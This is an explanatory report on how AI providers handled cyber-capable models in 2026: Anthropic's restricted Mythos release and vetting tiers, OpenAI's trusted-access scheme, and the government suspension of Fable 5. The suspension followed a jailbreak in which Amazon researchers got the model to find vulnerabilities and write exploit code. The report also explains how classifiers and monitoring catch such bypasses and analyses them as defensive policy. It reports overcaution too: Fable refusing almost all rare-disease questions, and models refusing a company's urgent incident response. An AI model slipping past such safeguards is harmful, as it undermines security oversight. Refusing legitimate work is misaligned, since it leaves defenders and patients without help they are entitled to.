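A threat report covers attackers whom a provider caught and decided to write about. Suppose attackers run 1,000 operations a year, and a provider detects 10 per cent of them and writes about one in 20 of those, so readers learn of five. If detection improves to 20 per cent, readers learn of ten, although the number of attacks has not changed. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else knows the detection rate, because calculating it would require a count of the operations that went undetected.

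These reports also cover only some of the attackers. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. A provider may leave out a case to protect an investigation or a victim, or because the case reflects badly on its safeguards. If Saade is right that a cautious state group would build its own system, the spies in these reports are those willing to use an American company's monitored service.

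Anthropic's reports would show the same drop in misuse of Claude whether safeguards had discouraged attackers or attackers had switched to running open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider could monitor them.

A provider also sees only part of the harm. Anthropic may see Claude collect a company's data without learning whether the attacker later sold it, and says it cannot follow an influence operation once the operation is live. It relies on outside sources for the rest. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led it to the operation in the Central African Republic. Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July 2026.

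Such overlaps make individual cases more credible, but they do not show how many cases there are in total. Records from victims and the firms that investigate break-ins could give a better estimate, since they include attacks carried out with any model or none. Investigators would still struggle to tell whether an intruder had used AI, because a familiar attack can leave the same traces whether a person or a model carried it out.

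## Claude Mythos, 2026: a model offered only to verified users

Monitoring catches attackers only after they have started. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent misuse earlier by choosing who could use a model. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. By October it had a regular application process with three levels of access, the lowest open to individuals. In September OpenAI instead gave the public access to a model that it rated a critical cyber risk, but restricted the model's hacking abilities.

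### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from its ability to write and reason about code, according to Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance and wrote working exploits for many of them.

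Such skills are dual use, because a company can repair its code with the same skills an attacker would use to break in. Anthropic could in principle have released the model with classifiers that blocked dangerous requests, but it planned to develop these on a less capable model first. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Without such safeguards, its best protection was to limit access to customers it had chosen.

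Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 25 times the price of Claude Haiku 4.5.

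On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, few of which were in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

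A week later Anthropic gave the members an upgrade, Mythos 5, which it soon had to suspend temporarily. It also released Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocked some cyber and biology requests.

### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

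Most partners' results are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws were real or how many the partners fixed. But Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in it (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
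| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The reviewers had checked only a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, or under 2 per cent of all candidates, and these fixes protect only the users who install them.

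Human review is the slowest step. If the outside firms did all their reviews after the April launch, they reviewed about 210 findings a week on average. At that rate, they would need more than two and a half years to get through the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had yet reviewed or reported. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

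Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the comparison from Anthropic's published records.

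The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding details, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It has published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check that it has not changed the details, but only after it releases them.

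Owning the code seems to matter more for patching flaws than having the strongest model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to any customer. That is over three times the number of open-source fixes in the table. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need a volunteer maintainer.

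### How the Cyber Verification Program works

Project Glasswing was invitation-only, though organisations lobbied to join. Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which let approved security workers use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026, it added Mythos models to the program and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, explains who needs to apply and how. Programmers who only want to review code or patch known flaws don't need to apply, because the ordinary models do that. If Claude blocks someone's security work, they can apply as an individual through an online portal, or an administrator can apply once for the whole organisation.

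Anthropic first checks applicants' identity. Individuals show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their work and declare that they have certain security controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. For the two higher tiers, these controls include background checks on staff and company-controlled devices.

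The evidence required depends on the tier. Red Team Access is for staff who carry out authorised attacks to test a system's defences. A firm can qualify for it with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, to a LinkedIn profile or screenshot.

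| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
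| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand causes delays | None |

Anthropic reviews every new Specialized Access application with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids or flight controls, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while their application for a higher one is pending. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

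No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Claude also refuses any request that states a malicious purpose. The safeguards on biology stay in place. Approved users may still find permitted security work blocked.

Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients, and for each service it offers them. In late 2026, Anthropic was approving services in which the firm's staff operated the model, and some defensive products that did not let customers direct it. It was not yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts, because people Anthropic had not checked could then use the model under the firm's approval.

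To guard against stolen API keys, Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting API keys for that tier. It recommends a system in which the customer's software proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential, so a thief who copied one would have much less time to use it.

### Why the programme needs data retention

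Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers after processing them. Security teams have an unusually good reason to want one, because their requests may contain the exact location of an unfixed flaw, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider's records.

Anthropic nevertheless requires data retention by default in the Cyber Verification Program so that it can look for misuse. If a provider deletes every request, it cannot connect a new warning sign to earlier ones from the same account, and its staff cannot go back and read a suspicious exchange.

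The conflict is strongest for verified users, such as professional testers, because their legitimate work resembles an attack. To tell whether someone has stolen a tester's login, Anthropic needs to know which systems the account has been used to test and how that use has changed.

Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work in the programme. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the records in cloud systems they control. This would reduce how much sensitive material Anthropic holds, but its investigators would need some way to examine those records. Until then, the exemption gives customers more privacy but makes Anthropic less likely to notice a thief or dishonest employee among them.

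### OpenAI released the model and restricted the ability

OpenAI also used verified access, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. In spring 2026, it gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests. It offered a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* described as OpenAI's most permissive model. The public version of GPT-5.5 kept its normal safeguards.

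In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model, and Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work on flaws and exploits, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

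In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated its next model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed the model by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It released Astra broadly on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but reserved the advanced cyber abilities for a few testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these testers included the US government and companies in the Trusted Access scheme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

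OpenAI promised in September that Daybreak Blue members would get the advanced abilities later, but they were still waiting in November. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, kept their standard safeguards for Blue members and refused fewer requests only for Red members. A hospital's security team with Blue access therefore had to choose between the strongest model with ordinary restrictions and an older model with fewer of them.

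OpenAI's approach lets a firm with nothing to do with security use a better model immediately, whereas Anthropic's choice in April denied Mythos Preview to programmers and scientists as well as hackers. But a broad release depends on the safeguards working. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring may stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic had already moved towards the same approach in June, when it released Fable 5 with cyber restrictions.

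False positives also do harm, because an honest defender may need help urgently. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defence. Quick approval for verified users reduces this problem, but an organisation that applies only after an attack begins may have to wait days.

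### The case for a head start

Restricted release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can find the same flaws. Once users have installed the fixes, those flaws are no longer useful to any attacker. If other companies are going to build models as capable as Mythos anyway, keeping it secret would waste that time, and releasing it to everyone would let attackers start looking for flaws as soon as defenders do.

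For a head start of length L to protect users from a particular flaw, the defenders must finish all their work within it:

time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install < L.

Mythos greatly shortened the first step, finding flaws. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. If checking a flaw took six weeks and most users installed the fix within another eight (both figures are invented), the steps after discovery would take 16 weeks. With a 30-week head start, defenders could get fixes to most users in time for flaws found in the first 14 weeks, but a three-week head start would be too short for any flaw.

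Defenders who move first also learn to handle more reports, which helps with flaws they find later. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, and many began using Mythos to write patches and check new code before releasing it. The argument is therefore strongest for organisations that can repair their own software and update their users automatically, as Mozilla can, and weaker for a volunteer project with a long queue of reports or a hospital that installs updates once a year.

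### Who has to wait

The first objection to selective access was about who received it. The 11 outside launch partners that Anthropic named were all American, and most were very large companies. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos. Small firms and poorer countries may need the most help because they often have few security staff, but they may also be the last to get access.

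Anthropic can answer that repairing shared software protects people who never use Mythos. A clinic in Kenya benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, if the clinic installs the update. For problems in customers' own systems, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that security companies would build the model into products their customers already used. Those customers might receive a suggested patch but could not ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also offered $35 million in usage credits for open-source security, and in October it opened Defense Access to individuals. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar programme for security companies.

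These measures shorten the wait, but some organisations still wait longer than others. The products cost money, and the clinic still needs someone who can act on an alert about its own software. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic considers the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. A competent and honest hospital can therefore be refused because of its government.

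### Who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) discussed the power that restricting access gives the two developers over security companies. These companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI profit from selling the restricted models and also sell their own security products, so a company they turn away may lose business to them or to an approved rival.

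It is also hard to define who counts as a defender. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on its model's abilities or use them for attacks, but some of these organisations also protect important public systems. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

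The reply is that someone has to decide who gets access while unrestricted release is dangerous, and the provider knows most about what its model can do. Since October, applicants have had published criteria, targets for most decisions and a chance to reapply. This is a clear improvement on private lobbying, but rejected applicants still have no independent judge. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body would come closer than a company's own rules to the outside standards Shevlane wanted. The US government's part in Specialized Access provides some outside scrutiny, although an electricity company abroad may not regard that government as neutral.

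### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It took about three weeks. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported.

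Differences that small could be due to chance, and the ranking soon changed. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed the company-network attack in seven of ten attempts, according to OpenAI. The simulations had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of what the models could do against weak networks than against a well-protected bank.

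However, a rival model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can use its abilities. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to people it had vetted. Defenders' lead over attackers therefore lasted longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but nobody knows how much longer because some attackers get past safeguards.

An open-weight model of the same strength would end the head start more decisively, because anyone can remove its safeguards. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in such models had made the debate irrelevant, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described a test in which small open models recognised a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. But most of them also flagged code in which the flaw had already been fixed, which leaves people the hard work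 of telling real flaws from false alarms. Drew Dennison, whose company Semgrep makes software for finding flaws, told SC Media in July that open models had not yet matched Mythos' most consequential abilities.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the best estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July it found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter lag holds, counting from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it might not hold for Mythos, because Mythos was such a large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend on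 a combined index of cyber tests.

By AISI's estimate, the first 50 organisations had between four and seven months to use Mythos before attackers could run a similar model without restrictions. An independent researcher who applied when Defense Access opened in October would have had a month at most.

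## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: general release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June 2026, two months after it limited Mythos Preview to chosen customers, Anthropic put an equally capable model, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only Project Glasswing members could use, but Anthropic added classifiers to block the model's most dangerous abilities. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

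### Three days on sale

Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. At those rates the million-invoice job would cost $25,000, ten times as much as with Claude Haiku 4.5, so Fable made more sense for difficult work. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that Fable made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, and estimated that a team would have needed more than two months.

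Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flagged one, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, was supposed to answer instead, and the user was supposed to be told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Before the launch, Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Participants in a public contest spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't prevent them all, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it could detect an attacker first.

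For that purpose it required every Fable customer, including those who used the model through a cloud company, to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Some customers objected. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft removed Fable from the models its own staff could choose in Copilot because the rule conflicted with its internal policy, but continued to offer Fable to customers.

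### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and acted on it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

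The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

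The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. One API account may serve employees from a dozen countries or thousands of a product's users, and even a passport check would identify only the person who opened the account. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls a worldwide shutdown "the path of least resistance" for a cloud service that so many customers share.

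The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department was probably relying on its export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

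These regulations are better suited to controlling a model's parameters than its answers. A foreign customer who uses an API never receives the parameters, and export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not single out any dangerous kind of answer. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, but thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Fable's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic disputed that they were.

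### How the safety margin works

A classifier typically estimates how dangerous a request looks, and the provider chooses the level at which to block it. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant blocking many that were probably harmless. It calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin, and Fable's was much larger than any earlier Claude model's.

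The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards may get Fable to do a task that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution, such as a routine search for bugs. Getting it to plan a whole attack would take a much more powerful jailbreak.

The cost falls on honest users, who greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

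harmful requests stopped = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

harmless requests blocked = 0.02 × 9,999,000 = 199,980

The classifier misses only ten harmful requests, but it blocks about 200 harmless ones for each harmful one it stops. With a smaller safety margin, it might catch 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of harmless ones. The provider would then block 180,000 fewer harmless requests but let through 50 harmful ones instead of ten. That change would be worth making if the 40 extra requests were for spam, but far too dangerous if the answer to any of them could help someone shut down a power grid.

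A high catch rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the classifier. A provider also needs to notice repeated attempts and block the account.

A second check can reduce false positives. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that examine an answer while the model is still writing it. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause it while a larger model checks the whole conversation to determine whether to release the answer. If this review cleared nine in ten of the false positives in the example, 20,000 would remain instead of 200,000. But reviews take time and computing power, and the second model may release some harmful answers.

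Fable's false positives were especially disruptive in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. Anthropic had intended to divert most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so many of these refusals were deliberate policy, not classifier errors. But in these tests, which used the API, Opus never took over and Fable returned empty answers. Empty answers would be a much bigger problem for a medical app than slightly weaker ones.

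### Did Fable add any risk?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a serious jailbreak that could make a "cyber weapon" usable, and that officials resorted to export controls after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

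Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added almost no marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. When it tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the same demonstration exploit for one of the vulnerabilities.

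Most outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the jailbreak only allowed people to review code for flaws, which defenders do every day, and that models of Mythos' class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

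Anthropic's comparison included much less capable models that were already on sale. If Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, withdrawing Fable does little to stop anyone from getting it. The objection that comparisons with rival models can hide a gradual rise in danger is therefore weak here.

The government had more reason to worry about what else a jailbreak might unlock. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help. But Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only Fable's safeguards keep its users from those abilities. Amazon had found a gap in the safeguards, and AISI had made progress towards a much larger one. Officials might reasonably have wanted to know how large the gap was before leaving Fable on sale.

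But they could have investigated that without an immediate ban, and the published evidence supports Anthropic's view that the gap was narrow. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders cannot rule out that it knew of something more serious.

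To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more. Blocked requests are answered by Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus's own safeguards block the request, an attacker may therefore get much the same help as before, while honest programmers lose Fable's help on some routine tasks. The classifier would be more useful if it also stopped related techniques that reached more dangerous abilities, but Anthropic gave a figure only for the technique Amazon reported.

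### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. In its June announcement, Anthropic proposed scoring every jailbreak on four criteria and said it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
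| Breadth | It works for a narrow task or target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The first criterion is essentially marginal risk. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on both that and breadth. It might score higher on ease, because the technique, as Anthropic describes it, seems to have taken little skill.

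The result depends on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic did not specify. Adding them, as Anthropic did when it scored banned accounts, could give a moderate total to a jailbreak that is easy and widely known but unlocks nothing new. Multiplying them would avoid that, but could give a low score to a dangerous jailbreak that only one expert knows about, even though it may become widely known within a week.

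A shared scale would help a government explain why it had acted and help a provider decide what to fix first. Someone would still have to do the scoring, and providers, who know their models best, lose money when a high score takes one off the market. Comparing a model with others also takes time, and Anthropic published its full results more than two weeks after the order. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against banks, Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a programme to reward researchers who report jailbreaks.

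### Nineteen days without Fable

After reading Anthropic's announcement on 12 June, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, according to his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The requests stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, just over four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived, and the API returned an error message that recommended Opus 4.8.

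Companies that resold access to Fable also had to withdraw it. GitHub suspended it across all Copilot products the same day and apologised to customers, but kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July, while users of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms had to wait a little longer.

A company might not have known that it was using Fable, because some software switches automatically to a provider's newest model and some reaches it through another supplier. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check internal tools, sales software and coding systems for connections to either model. The firm also warned that moving work to another model might require new tests or break a promise to a customer about how the company handled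 data.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, provides the best data on which models programmers used while Fable was suspended. Claude Code normally records which model helped with a change, so Hua could follow 297 developers whose public work on GitHub named Fable during its first three days on sale. In those three days, Fable appeared in 82.3 per cent of their proposed changes. During the suspension its share fell to 0.9 per cent, while Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6 per cent. After Fable returned, its share recovered to only 26.9 per cent.

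The last figure may have causes other than a lasting loss of trust. Hua selected these developers because they had tried Fable in its first three days, when curiosity was highest, so their use would probably have fallen anyway. Fable also came back with more false positives in coding. Subscribers could at first use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and they expected to pay extra for it within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports complaints about both changes. Anthropic later extended the period without extra charges to 12 July. Some developers may also have found Opus 4.8 good enough.

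Losing Fable made little measurable difference to its users' work. Hua compared these developers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, measuring the share of proposed changes that became part of a project within a week. Access to Fable raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. The Fable users proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the suspension.

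The measure could easily miss a real benefit. More than 90 per cent of the changes already succeeded before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua examined, developers had accepted 95 per cent of the successful changes themselves, so success often meant only that the author was satisfied. The study also doesn't measure time saved, and it leaves out private company code and work that people never attempted without Fable. It is good evidence that programmers could switch quickly, but weaker evidence that the two models were equally useful.

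Data on switching to other providers is much less reliable. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned article, tracked OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Anthropic's share of the text sent through it fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and this cheap open-weight model would have attracted customers anyway. The starting figure of zero is also wrong, because the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the total, according to the article's own daily data.

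Switching was easy for most of Hua's developers because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. They kept the same account, software and API, and only had to choose another model. A backup from the same provider would not have helped if the government had suspended the whole company or Anthropic had closed the customer's account.

A second provider protects against those risks but costs money to set up and test. In an invented example, a firm loses $5,000 for each day without its model and has a 10 per cent chance each year of a 19-day outage. Its expected loss is $9,500 a year. At the earlier cost of $20,000 to connect to a model, a second provider would take about two years to pay for itself. For a firm that would lose $50,000 a day, it would take less than three months. Small firms with modest losses may therefore be right to depend on one provider.

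Countries face a similar problem and have a harder time finding a backup. The order was meant to keep foreigners from using Fable, and it applied to allies as well as rivals. Chinese models are the obvious alternative, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, points out that China could restrict its companies' future models too. Neither government can take away open-weight models that a country has already downloaded, though these will fall behind newer ones.

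### Who decides on a release

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a more cooperative executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and to work with officials to choose those partners.

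The executive order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licences for new models, but the Commerce Department still used existing export law to require a licence for Fable and Mythos 5. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, so it was unfinished when Amazon's report reached the government.

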